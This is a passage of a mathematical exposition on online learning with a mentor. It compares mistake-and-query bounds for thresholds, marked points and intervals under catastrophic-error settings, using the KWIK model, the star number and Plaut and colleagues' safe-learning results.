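For thresholds, a short recursion gives the exact value. Let M(t, k) be the smallest number of thresholds with which an adversary can force t rounds on a learner with k allowed mistakes. The first input divides the thresholds into two groups:

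- If the learner asks, the adversary keeps the larger group. It still needs t − 1 rounds against k allowed mistakes, so this group must contain M(t − 1, k) thresholds.
- If the learner predicts the larger group's label, the adversary declares it wrong and keeps the smaller group. The learner now has one mistake fewer, so M(t − 1, k − 1) thresholds are enough there.
- If the learner predicts the smaller group's label, the adversary keeps the larger group, which is more than it needs.

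So M(t, k) = M(t − 1, k) + M(t − 1, k − 1). With no mistakes allowed, the sweep shows that M(t, 0) = t + 1. Write C(t, j) for the number of ways to choose j items out of t. These numbers follow the same addition rule, known as Pascal's rule, and the solution is

M(t, k) = C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1).

For n thresholds, the extended Littlestone dimension is therefore the largest t for which this sum is at most n. Boardman's formula for the number of floors that t drops can cover with k + 1 eggs is the same sum without the term C(t, 0) = 1. A building with 36 floors has 37 possible answers, because an egg may break even when dropped from the first floor. For 37 thresholds and one allowed mistake, the formula gives eight rounds.

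With n = 1,000 and k = 1, the sum for t = 44 is 1 + 44 + 946 = 991, and for t = 45 it is 1,036. The adversary can thus force 44 rounds but not 45. The same calculation gives the other values:

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes plus queries, 1,000 thresholds | Mistakes plus queries, 1 million thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 44 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 18 | 181 |
| 3 | 12 | 70 |
| No limit | 9 | 19 |

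The total number of mistakes and questions can never fall below the Littlestone dimension, because an adversary that follows the ordinary mistake tree forces either a mistake or a question on every round. For 1,000 thresholds, the total reaches this minimum of 9 once the learner is allowed seven mistakes.

The first allowed mistake accounts for almost all of the reduction in the worst case. It removes 955 rounds, while the second removes 26 and the third removes six. Sayedi and colleagues find a similar pattern for monotone disjunctions, rules that give label 1 when at least one of a hidden set of features is present. With n features, they describe a learner that makes at most n/2 mistakes and whose mistakes and queries together never exceed n. A learner that must never make a mistake needs exponentially many queries for the same class. A system whose mistakes are irreparable cannot allow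 even one, so it has to make these extra queries.

Zhang and Chaudhuri also prove that the threshold formula is an upper bound for every finite class. No class of 1,000 hypotheses can force more than 999, 44, 18 or 12 rounds for these budgets, however large its VC dimension. So thresholds, which have a VC dimension of 1, are as hard as any class of the same size, for any number of allowed mistakes.

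### When only the mentor reveals labels

The reduction from 999 to 44 disappears if the learner sees a label only when it asks, as in the protocol of Plaut and colleagues.

The adversary can run the same sweep but repeat each input until the learner asks about it. Any deterministic learner that guarantees at most k mistakes must then ask about each input by that input's (2k + 1)th appearance. Until it asks about input j, it has no information that separates the cut-off j − 1 from the cut-off N, so it behaves identically in both cases. If it acted 2k + 1 times on input j without asking, it would choose one of the two labels at least k + 1 times. One of the two cut-offs would make all of those choices wrong, which would break the guarantee.

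The adversary can therefore force N − 1 queries for any finite k, though the game may take longer. With 1,000 cut-offs and one allowed mistake, the adversary needs at most 2,997 rounds to force all 999 queries. Enumeration needs at most 999 queries and makes no mistakes, so allowing mistakes does not reduce the worst-case number of queries.

In the other model, a mistake helps the learner only because the learner finds out about it. A collapse of the bridge would be hard to miss, but a crossing with a 1% chance of collapse usually looks exactly like a safe one.

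### A continuum of cut-offs

For any fixed number k of allowed mistakes, the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The extended Littlestone dimension of thresholds on [0,1] is therefore infinite for every finite k, as Zhang and Chaudhuri note, so even a learner allowed a thousand mistakes has no upper limit on its queries.

Against a deterministic learner, the halving adversary still makes every prediction wrong. If the learner asks about a midpoint instead, the mentor can truthfully give either label. Either way, half of the interval remains, and the label of its midpoint is again undetermined. Mistakes and queries therefore total exactly T after T rounds. If the learner is allowed a thousand mistakes in a million rounds, it has to ask at least 999,000 times.

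### How many mistakes a query can prevent

A learner can also randomize both its predictions and its choice of when to ask. The coin-flip adversary works against such a learner too, because the true label in each round is a fair coin toss, independent of everything the learner has seen.

Let M be the number of mistakes and Q the number of queries. The learner also has to decide whether to ask without any information about the current coin, so the chance of a mistake in a round is half the chance that it does not ask in that round. Adding this up over all T rounds gives

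expected M = (T − expected Q) / 2.

The expectation here is over both the coin tosses and the learner's own randomness. By the equation, expected M plus half of expected Q is T/2. Because this is an average over all coin sequences, the sum must be at least T/2 for some particular sequence. That sequence gives a fixed list of inputs and a cut-off for which the expected number of mistakes, now over the learner's randomness alone, is at least (T − expected Q)/2.

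Suppose T is 1,000,000 and the learner asks 10,000 times. It makes at least 495,000 mistakes in expectation, compared with 500,000 for a learner that never asks. If it asks on half of all rounds, it makes at least 250,000. To keep the expected number of mistakes to at most one, it must ask at least 999,998 times.

Each query prevents half a mistake on average, no matter how the learner chooses when to ask. So if the number of queries is sublinear in T, the share of rounds with a mistake approaches one half.

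If each mistake is fatal with probability 1%, the learner's chance of survival falls below one half after 139 rounds in which it acts without asking. A learner that asks 10,000 times in a million rounds acts without asking 990,000 times.

### Why a perfect mentor does not help

The engineer's answers are always right, and each one also settles many other inputs. If she lets a truck cross, every lighter truck is safe too. After 20 answers in the halving game, the undetermined part of the line is less than a millionth of its original length, but the adversary chooses the next input from that part.

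More feedback about past rounds would not change this either. In the coin-flip game, a learner that knows the scheme can already infer every earlier label from the positions of the inputs. A query adds only the current label, which does not help predict the next coin flip.

Plaut and colleagues observe that online learning is hopeless if an adversary may draw the correct action at random on every round, since the learner can then do no better than guess. Restricting the adversary to simple rules does not prevent this, because the coin-flip sequence produces labels that are just as random but all consistent with a single threshold.

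The learner would also remain stuck if it could choose its own questions. Daga and Ramu cite a theorem of Auer and Long that the best total of mistakes and questions is smaller than the best mistake bound without such questions by a factor of at most about 2.41. For 1,000 thresholds, both numbers are around ten. For thresholds on a continuum, the mistake bound is infinite, so the total is infinite too.

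## One marked point: finite Littlestone dimension, unlimited questions

Thresholds on a continuum have infinite Littlestone dimension, but even a small Littlestone dimension does not guarantee that a class is safe to learn with a mentor's help. The simplest example is the class in which each hypothesis marks exactly one input, giving it label 1 and all other inputs label 0.

Suppose a patient has a life-threatening allergy to exactly one of the compounds a hospital stocks, and nobody knows which. The inputs are the compounds, and the labels are 0 for "give" and 1 for "withhold". The mentor is an allergist who can test a compound before the patient gets it. Withholding everything would prevent a reaction, but it would be wrong for every compound except one.

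### Why the VC and Littlestone dimensions are both 1

Any single input can have either label, depending on where the mark is, so the VC dimension is at least 1. No hypothesis gives label 1 to two inputs, so the class shatters no pair, and the VC dimension is exactly 1. On ten inputs from a larger set, the class produces 11 labellings, ten with one mark and one with none. Thresholds also produce 11, so even the number of labellings does not distinguish the two classes.

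A mistake tree of depth two would need a hypothesis that gives label 1 at both the root and the next node. No hypothesis does so if the two nodes hold different inputs. If they hold the same input, no hypothesis fits a branch that gives that input two different labels. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 1, even when there are infinitely many inputs. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) uses marked points on the real line as an example of an infinite class with this dimension.

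For a new input, label 1 would leave one hypothesis and label 0 would leave all the rest, so Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm predicts 0. It predicts 0 for every input until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the marked point. It therefore makes at most one mistake, however long the horizon. In the hospital, this means giving the patient one compound after another until one of them causes the reaction.

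### A learner that may not err

No matter how many compounds the allergist has cleared, any untested one could be the dangerous one. A learner that must not err therefore has to ask about every new input until only one candidate is left. Sayedi and colleagues note that this takes up to 2ⁿ − 1 queries for n-bit inputs, which is 1,048,575 for 20 bits. If the inputs are real numbers, the number of queries has no finite bound, and a learner that meets a new input on every round has to ask on every round.

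With thresholds, the adversary had to present the inputs in a particular order to force so many queries, but here any order of distinct inputs works. Letting the learner choose its own questions would not help. Binary search finds one of 1,000 cut-offs with ten questions, but finding one marked input among 1,000 can take 999, because the answer "unmarked" rules out only one hypothesis, whichever input the learner asks about.

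### How common the pattern is

A single marked point is the only source of this gap. In their paper on the eluder dimension, Li and colleagues measure the largest pattern of marked points in a class by its star number. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for each input in the set, some hypothesis differs from a fixed base hypothesis on that input and on no other in the set. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) describes it as the quantity that characterizes active learning, where the learner picks its questions from a pool. The star number is 2 for thresholds and N − 1 for one marked point among N inputs.

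Their proof that a large KWIK dimension requires a large pattern of marked points or of thresholds uses Ramsey theory, which studies the regularities that any sufficiently large structure must contain. The proof starts with a long list of inputs, each of which a learner that never errs would have to ask about. For each input, some wrong hypothesis agrees with the true rule on every earlier input but disagrees on this one. For each pair of inputs, the earlier input's wrong hypothesis either agrees or disagrees with the true rule on the later input. By Ramsey's theorem, a long list contains a sizeable sublist in which the same case holds for every pair. If they always agree, each wrong hypothesis disagrees with the true rule on just one input of the sublist, which gives the pattern of marked points. If they always disagree, each wrong hypothesis disagrees from its own input onward, which gives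 the pattern of thresholds. A list of a million inputs must contain one of the two patterns of length at least ten.

A class with arbitrarily large threshold patterns has infinite Littlestone dimension. Every infinite class has infinite KWIK dimension, by Hanneke's argument. So an infinite class with finite Littlestone dimension must contain marked-point patterns of every size.

Some ordinary rules form large finite classes with the same problem. A conjunction gives label 1 only if every feature in some hidden set is present, as when a treatment suits only patients who meet several criteria at once. Li and colleagues, who introduced the KWIK model, note that a learner can find a conjunction of n features with n + 1 mistakes but may need exponentially many queries if it must not err. With 20 features, for example, 184,756 inputs have exactly ten features present. For each of these inputs,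 the conjunction that requires its ten features gives label 1 only to that input. A learner that never errs may therefore need 184,755 queries to find the one marked input, while a learner that may guess makes at most 21 mistakes.

### Several marked points

If up to l inputs can be marked, the Littlestone dimension is l. The extended Littlestone dimension is the total number of mistakes and queries that an adversary can force. Zhang and Chaudhuri calculate that, for this class on an infinite set of inputs, it is infinite if the learner is allowed fewer than l mistakes, and exactly l if the learner is allowed l or more.

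The second part holds because a learner makes at most l mistakes and asks no questions if it calls every new input unmarked and remembers the marked inputs it has seen.

For the first part, the adversary keeps presenting new inputs. It answers "unmarked" when the learner asks and announces the opposite label when the learner predicts. Each wrong prediction uses one of the learner's allowed mistakes and at most one of the adversary's marks. A learner with fewer than l allowed mistakes therefore runs out of them while at least one mark may still be unplaced, so it has to ask about every new input from then on.

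The same strategy works on a finite set of inputs until all have appeared. The table compares up to three marked points among 1,000 inputs with the 1,000 thresholds from earlier. Both columns assume the learner sees every label.

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes plus queries, up to three marked points | Mistakes plus queries, thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 999 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 18 |
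| 3 | 3 | 12 |

For marked points, the first two allowed mistakes bring no benefit, and the third removes the need to ask at all.

An exception to a known rule is also a marked point, which is why even a few possible exceptions are so harmful when realizability fails. Zhang and Chaudhuri show that if the class has up to d marked points and the true labels may depart from it on l further inputs, an adversary can force unlimited abstentions from any learner allowed fewer than l + d mistakes. The same result holds for randomized learners when the limit applies to the expected number of mistakes.

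### A mark in a random place

The adversary doesn't need to react to the learner. Suppose it lists T different inputs, marks one at random, and presents them in order to a learner that may ask a mentor at most q times.

Consider what the learner does as long as every answer so far has been "unmarked". If it gives the marked input label 0, it makes a mistake. To avoid all mistakes, it must either ask about the marked input or give it label 1 without asking. It can afford to give label 1 without asking only once, because at most one such guess can be right. So at most q + 1 of the T possible positions of the mark let the learner through without a mistake, and its chance of making none is at most

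(q + 1) / T.

The bound also holds for a randomized learner, since it holds for every outcome of the learner's coin tosses. A learner can achieve the bound by asking about the first q inputs and, if none is marked, declaring the next one marked and the rest unmarked.

With a million rounds and 10,000 queries, the chance of making no mistake is about 1%. For a 99% chance, the learner needs 989,999 queries. Accepting a 1% risk of a mistake therefore saves only about 1% of the queries.

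A learner that never asks and calls everything on this list unmarked makes one mistake in a million rounds, which is extremely good by ordinary standards. If a mistake is fatal with probability 1%, the learner survives with probability 99%. But if every mistake is a catastrophe, it is certain to cause one, and a learner that first makes 10,000 queries still causes one with probability of about 99%.

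The total stays at one mistake because the inputs are all different. If inputs can repeat and the learner sees labels only when it queries them, the adversary can force many more mistakes. For example, it can show each of 20,000 inputs 50 times. With 10,000 queries, the learner can check at most half of the inputs. If it never queries the marked input and treats it as unmarked, it makes 50 mistakes. Averaged over the possible positions of the mark, any learner with this many queries makes at least 25 mistakes. Labeling some of the unqueried inputs as marked does not lower this average, because all but one of those labels would be wrong. If the share of rounds with a query goes to zero as the horizon grows, the adversary can repeat each input more and more often, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit.

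This is consistent with Plaut and colleagues' theorem that a learner with a mentor can avoid catastrophe when the class has finite Littlestone dimension, because the theorem also assumes locality. Under locality, a marked input surrounded by unmarked ones can carry almost no risk. Without it, finite Littlestone dimension and a perfect mentor are not enough for that guarantee.

### Which catastrophes are survivable

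Finite Littlestone dimension still helps a learner that sees every label. If the dimension is d and each mistake is fatal with probability p, the learner survives with probability at least (1 − p)^d, however long it runs. For p = 1%, this bound is 99% when d is 1 and about 82% when d is 20.

If every mistake is a catastrophe, the Littlestone dimension d limits the number of catastrophes to d but doesn't rule them out. That protects someone who can survive a few of them. A company with a thousand delivery drones can lose one to a power line that is missing from its maps, and then route the others around it. The company can recover from that crash even if the drone is beyond repair, whereas the patient with the allergy can't recover from even one catastrophe.

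### Where the KWIK model comes from

Li and colleagues developed the KWIK model for reinforcement learning rather than safety. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions. The Rmax algorithm, for instance, estimates the result of each action in each situation and tracks which estimates rest on enough experience to count as known. It then steers the agent toward situations and actions whose results are still unknown. The KWIK model applies the same distinction between known and unknown to prediction in general. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) links the KWIK model to an older model called reliable learning.

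In Li and colleagues' example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small road network and wants to take the cheapest of three paths. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. On its first trip, the agent takes the middle path and learns that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. An agent that fits weights to these data might choose 1, 1 and 1. It would then estimate that the middle path costs 13 and the other two cost 14 each, so it would never leave the middle path, although the top path actually costs 12.

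A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from what it has seen. The features (0, 1, 1) are the difference between the two lists above, so the stretch with those features must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are. The features (0, 0, 1) are not a combination of the two lists, so the learner cannot determine their cost. The agent provisionally assumes that this cost is zero, tries the top path, and finds that the path has the lowest cost.

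In this setting, "I don't know" is a reason to try something, but it is a reason not to when the learner faces irreparable harm. Plaut and colleagues point out that work on reinforcement learning usually assumes either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

### A class that needs few questions

The road example shows the class that suits the KWIK model best, linear functions without noise. The output is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner stores each input it asks about with the answer. When a new input is a linear combination of stored inputs, the same combination of their answers gives the exact output. Otherwise the learner asks for its output. At most d inputs can be linearly independent, so the learner asks at most d times and never errs, even though there are infinitely many possible weights and an adversary picks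 the inputs.

This result depends on the kind of answer, because infinite classes with two labels always need an unlimited number of queries. A numerical answer can rule out almost all the remaining hypotheses at once, whereas one of two labels may leave infinitely many. For example, an engineer who told the truck driver how many tonnes the bridge had to spare would settle the weight limit with one answer. If the mentor reported only whether the weighted sum was positive, the threshold problem would return and the number of queries would again be unlimited.

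Some finite classes with two labels are just as easy. A parity rule gives label 1 if an odd number of the bits in some hidden set are 1. The method for linear functions works here too, with sums that keep track only of odd and even. Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension, which equals the KWIK dimension, is then at most the number of bits. The following comparison is for 20-bit inputs:

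| Class | Hypotheses | VC | Littlestone | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a hidden set of bits | 1,048,576 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| One marked input | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 | 1,048,575 |

The two classes have the same inputs and the same number of hypotheses. A learner that must not err needs 20 questions for the class with the higher VC dimension, but may need more than a million for the class with VC dimension 1. Ranking classes by VC dimension can therefore put them in the wrong order for such a learner.

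Noise increases the number of questions the learner needs. For noisy linear functions, the bound of Li and colleagues grows roughly as d³/ε⁴, where ε is the permitted error, and the learner may fail with a small probability δ. A single inaccurate answer anywhere in the run counts as failure, so even this relaxed version of the model limits the total risk over the run, not the average per round.

### Is it too strict to allow no mistakes?

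Balsubramani calls the requirement of absolute certainty "excessively strong" for the marked-point class, and Sayedi and colleagues say that very few problems can be solved effectively in the KWIK model. Both favour allowing a few mistakes. For one marked point, this reduces the number of queries from 2ⁿ − 1 to zero.

If a mistake has a price, accepting it can be better than paying for the queries needed to avoid it. With 20-bit inputs, avoiding the one mistake can take about a million queries, so in the worst case it is worthwhile only if the mistake costs more than a million times as much as a query. At a dollar per query, that is about a million dollars, which few people would pay to save a parcel.

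The argument fails when the one allowed mistake is the event the learner must avoid. Allowing one mistake with the patient's compounds means allowing the reaction. Milder relaxations help little. With up to l marked points, the number of queries is still unlimited even if the learner may make l − 1 mistakes. With one randomly placed mark, allowing a small chance of a mistake saves only a small share of the queries.

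Balsubramani also argues for caution, using the example of a general practitioner who sees a patient with unusual symptoms. The doctor can make a diagnosis that may be catastrophic, or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. Referral makes sense if such patients are rare. A doctor in the position of the marked-point learner would have to refer every patient whose symptoms were new.

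## Intervals with a mentor and random inputs

An adversary can present one candidate for the marked point after another, but inputs drawn uniformly from [0,1] have probability 0 of ever hitting it. A learner that calls everything unmarked is therefore right on every round with probability 1. If the marked region has any width, however small, this learner has a positive probability of error on each round.

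In the class of intervals, each hypothesis labels the inputs between two endpoints 1 and all others 0. Suppose an emergency drug saves patients whose blood reading lies in a certain range, who would die without it, and kills everyone else. If patients arrive at random and we express each reading as a percentile, the readings are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mentor is a specialist who knows the range.

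Intervals have VC dimension 2. They can label any two inputs in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three inputs and leaves out the middle one.

### A safe mentor and a near-certain catastrophe

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that occasional help from a mentor is not enough to prevent catastrophic mistakes in this setting. Their theorem assumes that inputs are independent and uniform on [0,1], that the mentor's rule is an interval, and that every mistake is fatal, but it does not assume locality. Under these conditions, any learner that makes a sublinear number of queries has worst-case regret that tends to 1 as the horizon T grows.

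The mentor never causes a catastrophe, so the learner's regret is its chance of making at least one mistake. A regret near 1 means that the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe.

The proof hides a narrow interval where the learner is unlikely to look. Let g be the largest number of queries that the learner may make in T rounds. We cut the line into f equal sections, with

f = √((g + 1)T),

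then pick one section at random and make it the mentor's interval.

The number of sections, f, has to lie between g and T. With fewer than g sections, the learner could query all of them. With far more than T, the hidden section would probably never receive an input, so the learner could safely ignore it. The formula puts f near the geometric mean of g and T. As the horizon grows, the share of sections the learner can query shrinks to zero, while the average number of inputs per section, T/f, grows without limit.

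As long as every answer has been 0, the hidden section is equally likely to be any of the sections the learner has not queried. The first query misses it with probability (f − 1)/f. If the first query misses, a query in a second section misses with probability (f − 2)/(f − 1), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, each numerator cancels the next denominator, so k queries in different sections all miss with probability (f − k)/f. The learner therefore fails to find the interval with probability at least 1 − g/f.

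The learner's ignorance of the hidden section does harm only if an input falls there. Plaut and colleagues show that the probability that none does is at most e^(−T/(16f)).

Suppose now that the learner has not found the interval and that at least one input falls in it. There are two cases:

- If the learner answers 0 whenever it acts in an unqueried section, it is wrong on every input in the hidden section.
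- If it ever answers 1 in an unqueried section, it is right only if that section happens to be the hidden one. At least f − g sections are still candidates, so the chance of this is at most 1/(f − g).

In the example, withholding the drug from every unfamiliar patient kills those in the range, and giving it to an unfamiliar patient is almost always fatal. Together, these steps give

regret ≥ (1 − 1/(f − g)) · (1 − g/f − e^(−T/(16f))).

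This is an average over the possible positions of the interval, so at least one position gives a regret this high.

The proof assumes a fixed limit on queries, but replacing it with a limit on their average number does not help the learner. Plaut and colleagues stop such a learner once it has made √(gT) queries, where g is the average. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can far exceed its average, shows that the probability of reaching this cap is at most √(g/T). That probability goes to zero, so the cap hardly changes the learner's regret, and the theorem applies to the capped learner.

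### A million rounds

For T = 1,000,000 and g = 1,000, f is about 31,600. Each section covers about 0.003% of the line and receives about 32 inputs on average. The terms of the bound are as follows:

- The learner finds the interval with probability at most g/f, or 3.2%.
- The bound on the chance that no input reaches the hidden section is 13.9%.
- A guess of 1 is right with probability at most 0.003%.

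The regret is therefore at least about 0.83.

The second term favors the learner far too much. A section that receives 32 inputs on average is empty with probability about e^−31.6, or two in a hundred trillion. Using this value instead of 13.9%, the same construction gives a regret of about 0.97.

The counting argument for a randomly placed marked point improves the bound further. The only new possibility is that the hidden section receives no input, so the learner's chance of making no mistake is at most

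(g + 1)/f + (1 − 1/f)^T.

We can now choose the number of sections that makes this limit as low as possible, which is about T/ln(T/g).

| Queries in a million rounds | Number of sections | Chance of no mistake, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 145,000 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 217,000 | 5.6% |
| 100,000 | 434,000 | 33% |
| 500,000 | 1,443,000 | 85% |

Even a learner that asks the mentor about every tenth patient has at most a one-in-three chance of finishing the run without a catastrophic mistake. To have a 99% chance, it must ask on at least 86% of rounds.

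### An interval that narrows with the horizon

The proof uses a different interval for each horizon T. If the interval stays the same as the horizon grows, a simple learner succeeds. It asks the mentor on each of the first √T rounds. If it finds the interval, it then asks only about inputs that could still be inside or outside it. If it doesn't, it answers 0 from then on. With a million rounds, the learner starts with 1,000 queries and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing an interval that covers 1% of the line.

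The learner doesn't know how wide the interval is. After 1,000 answers of 0, it can be fairly confident that the interval covers less than 0.3% of the line, because a wider one would have contained at least one of those inputs with probability of at least 95%. But an interval that covers 0.001% of the line has a 99% chance of containing none of them, and about ten of the remaining 999,000 inputs would fall in it.

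A trial of g random cases reveals dangers that occur more often than about once in g cases, but dangers as rare as one in T appear in a run of T rounds. If the number of queries is sublinear in T, the ratio between these two frequencies grows with T, and the proof chooses an interval that inputs fall into with a frequency between the two. An unlucky patient population would cause the same failure as an adversary, since the inputs are random and only the rule is unfavourable.

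Locality would remove the danger by limiting the harm from each mistake. It assumes that a wrong action's risk of catastrophe is at most L times the distance to an input for which the action would have been right. A mistake in one of the 31,600 sections then carries a risk of at most L/63,200. With L = 1, the 32 or so mistakes in the hidden section add at most about 0.05% to the chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues use their theorem to argue that a learner needs some assumption of this kind. They show that, with locality, finite VC dimension is enough on random inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to settings where the learner's actions change which situations it meets next. Without locality, whether finite VC dimension is enough depends on the hypothesis class.

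### Thresholds under the same inputs

Random inputs make thresholds easy for a learner with a mentor, even if every mistake is fatal. Suppose the drug instead helps everyone with a reading up to some cut-off and kills everyone above it. Like the bridge learner, this one never errs if it asks the mentor about every input in the disagreement region, which is the gap between the highest reading with label 1 and the lowest with label 0.

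The learner asks about the t-th input only if it is closer to the cut-off than every earlier input on its side. At most two of the first t inputs can be the closest on their side, one on each side. Since the inputs are independent and drawn from the same distribution, each of them is equally likely to be the latest, so the learner asks on round t with probability at most 2/t.

On the first round, this probability is capped at 1. Adding up the rounds gives an expected total of at most

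1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/T,

which is close to 2 ln T. For a million rounds, the total is about 28, and for a billion it is about 42. The actual number in a million rounds typically differs from the average by about five.

The same argument works for any fixed source, uniform or not, and the learner does not need to know the source. Randomness affects only the number of queries. If the inputs arrive in increasing order, as in the sweep against the bridge learner, this learner queries the mentor more often but still makes no mistakes.

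### Guessing in the gap

Without a mentor, the threshold learner has to guess whenever an input falls in the gap. Suppose it sees the true label after every round and the cut-off comes from the uniform distribution.

The cut-off and the first t inputs are then t + 1 random points. The latest input lies in the gap if it is next to the cut-off in the order of these points, which happens with probability 2/(t + 1). Given the gap, the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The learner's best guess is to treat the input as if the cut-off lay in the longer of the two parts into which the input divides the gap. The guess is wrong if the cut-off is in the shorter part, which makes up a quarter of the gap on average. So even the best learner errs on round t with probability

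1/4 × 2/(t + 1) = 1/(2(t + 1)).

The sum over T rounds is close to half of ln T. In a million rounds, the learner makes about 6.7 mistakes on average, and every tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds about 1.15. Because 6.7 is the lowest possible average over all cut-offs, every learner has some cut-off for which its expected number of mistakes is at least that high.

The learner is very likely to make at least one mistake. A million inputs cut the line into 1,000,001 pieces. For any given list of inputs, only one pattern of labels matches all of a deterministic learner's guesses, so the learner makes no mistakes only if the cut-off lies in one particular piece. The longest piece is about 14.4 millionths long on average, so the chance of a run without mistakes is at most about one in 70,000. The learner that asks roughly 28 questions is certain to make no mistakes.

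If each mistake is fatal with probability 1% instead, the best guessing learner survives a million rounds with probability of at least 93%.

### Low error without certainty

Intervals are not much harder than thresholds for a learner that is allowed to make mistakes. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) analyses the Closure algorithm, which gives an input label 1 only if every hypothesis consistent with the earlier labels does. For intervals, it gives label 1 only to inputs between two earlier inputs with label 1.

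This algorithm errs on round t only if the latest input has label 1 and lies outside the range of the earlier inputs with label 1. At most two of the first t inputs are the outermost with label 1, so the chance that the latest is one of them, and therefore the chance of an error, is again at most 2/t. If the algorithm sees every label, it makes at most about 28 mistakes in a million rounds on average, wherever the interval is, and about seven if the interval is one of the 31,600 narrow sections. Hanneke proves that the algorithm's expected error after m examples is of order d/m, where d is the VC dimension, for every class in which the overlap of two hypotheses' label-1 regions is also the label-1 region of a hypothesis in the class.

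So the guarantee from finite VC dimension holds for both classes. They differ in whether the learner can narrow down which inputs it might get wrong. A threshold learner is uncertain only about inputs in one shrinking gap. For an interval learner that has seen only label 0, the disagreement region is the whole line except the points it has already seen, because a sufficiently narrow interval fits between any two of them. To be sure of avoiding mistakes, it must ask about every new input until it finds the interval.

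Once the learner has seen a label 1, it is uncertain only about inputs in one gap around each end point of the interval. At most four inputs border these gaps, so the learner queries the mentor on round t with probability at most 4/t. If the interval covers a tenth of the line, the learner needs ten queries on average to find it and at most about 53 more in a million rounds. If the interval is so narrow that no input lands in it during those rounds, the learner queries the mentor in every one of them.

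### How fast the disagreement region shrinks

Researchers in active learning have measured this difference in detail. The CAL algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, applies the enumeration algorithm's rule to random inputs and requests only the labels it cannot deduce from earlier ones. The number of labels it requests depends on the probability that a new input falls in the disagreement region.

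Hanneke bounds this probability by generalizing the argument about neighbours of the cut-off. The general argument uses the smallest subset of a list of labelled inputs that leaves the same version space as the full list. For thresholds, this subset consists of the two inputs next to the cut-off. If the other labelled inputs do not determine an input's label, the subset must include that input, since leaving it out would enlarge the version space. Each of t random inputs is equally likely to be the latest, so the probability that the learner has to ask on round t is at most the average size of the subset divided by t.

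The largest possible size of this subset is the star number, which also measures the largest pattern of marked points in a class. If s is the star number, the chance of a query on round t is therefore at most s/t, and the expected number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the horizon when s is finite. Hanneke also gives a version that holds with high probability instead of on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the disagreement region after m random inputs has probability at most

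(21s + 16 ln(3/δ))/m.

For thresholds, this is about 1.3% after 10,000 inputs if δ is 1%. The average is much smaller, at most 0.02%.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, introduced the star number and showed that it is 2 for thresholds but infinite for intervals. Any number of distinct points form a star pattern, because a small enough interval around each point contains none of the others. The star number is at least the VC dimension, but no function of the VC dimension bounds it from above.

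Their most useful example for a cautious learner lies between these two. If every interval in the class has width at least w, the star number on [0,1] is between 2/w and 2/w + 2, with 2/w rounded down to a whole number. A learner that knows this minimum width can eventually rule out the existence of a hidden interval, because gaps between inputs with label 0 become too small to hold one. The following table uses the s/t bound for a million random inputs and a learner that makes no mistakes:

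| Smallest possible width | VC dimension | Star number, at most | Expected queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 22 | 257 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 202 | 1,900 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 2,002 | 14,400 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 20,002 | 98,000 |
| No minimum | 2 | infinite | 1,000,000 |

A known minimum width is thus enough to reverse the conclusion of Plaut and colleagues' theorem. For any fixed w, the learner never errs and makes a sublinear number of queries. The VC dimension is 2 in every row, so it can't be used to predict how many queries the learner needs.

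Someone would have to justify the minimum width from knowledge of the subject, since a sample of zeros cannot establish it. For example, a pharmacologist might have reason to believe that a drug's effect cannot appear and disappear within a hundredth of the range of readings. If that belief is wrong, the learner may make mistakes without warning.

The star number describes the worst case over all data sources and true rules, while the disagreement coefficient, an older measure, describes a particular source and true rule. For each r, there is some probability that a random input falls where any of the hypotheses that differ from the true rule on at most a share r of inputs disagree. The coefficient is the largest value, over all r, of this probability divided by r.

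For a threshold away from the ends of the line, the hypotheses within distance r have cut-offs at most r to either side. They disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so the coefficient is 2. For an interval of width w, if r is smaller than w, each end point can move by at most r in either direction. The hypotheses then disagree on a total length of 4r, and the ratio is 4. If r is at least w, the hypotheses also include tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so they disagree almost everywhere. The ratio is then 1/r, which can be as large as 1/w.

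The coefficient for an interval is therefore about 4 or 1/w, whichever is larger. It is 10 for an interval that covers a tenth of the line, but about 31,600 for the narrow interval in the proof. This matches the average number of queries needed to find the interval, which is 1/w. However, the learner cannot calculate the coefficient in advance, because it depends on the rule the learner is trying to find.

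Hanneke and Yang prove that the disagreement coefficient and almost all other measures from the active-learning literature equal the star number in the worst case. They also show that an infinite star number increases the number of labels needed even by learners that only want a low error rate. Without noise, a learner that picks its own questions from a large pool needs only on the order of ln(1/ε) labels to reach error ε on thresholds, but at least on the order of 1/ε on intervals, where choosing the questions helps little, as with one marked point.

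The star number matters much less if the learner gets all labels without having to query for them. Hanneke shows that for learners that may pick any hypothesis consistent with m examples, the worst-case expected error is of order 1/m if the star number is finite and (ln m)/m if it is infinite. These rates differ only by a logarithmic factor, while the number of queries for a learner that must not err can differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

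### Learners that may decline to answer

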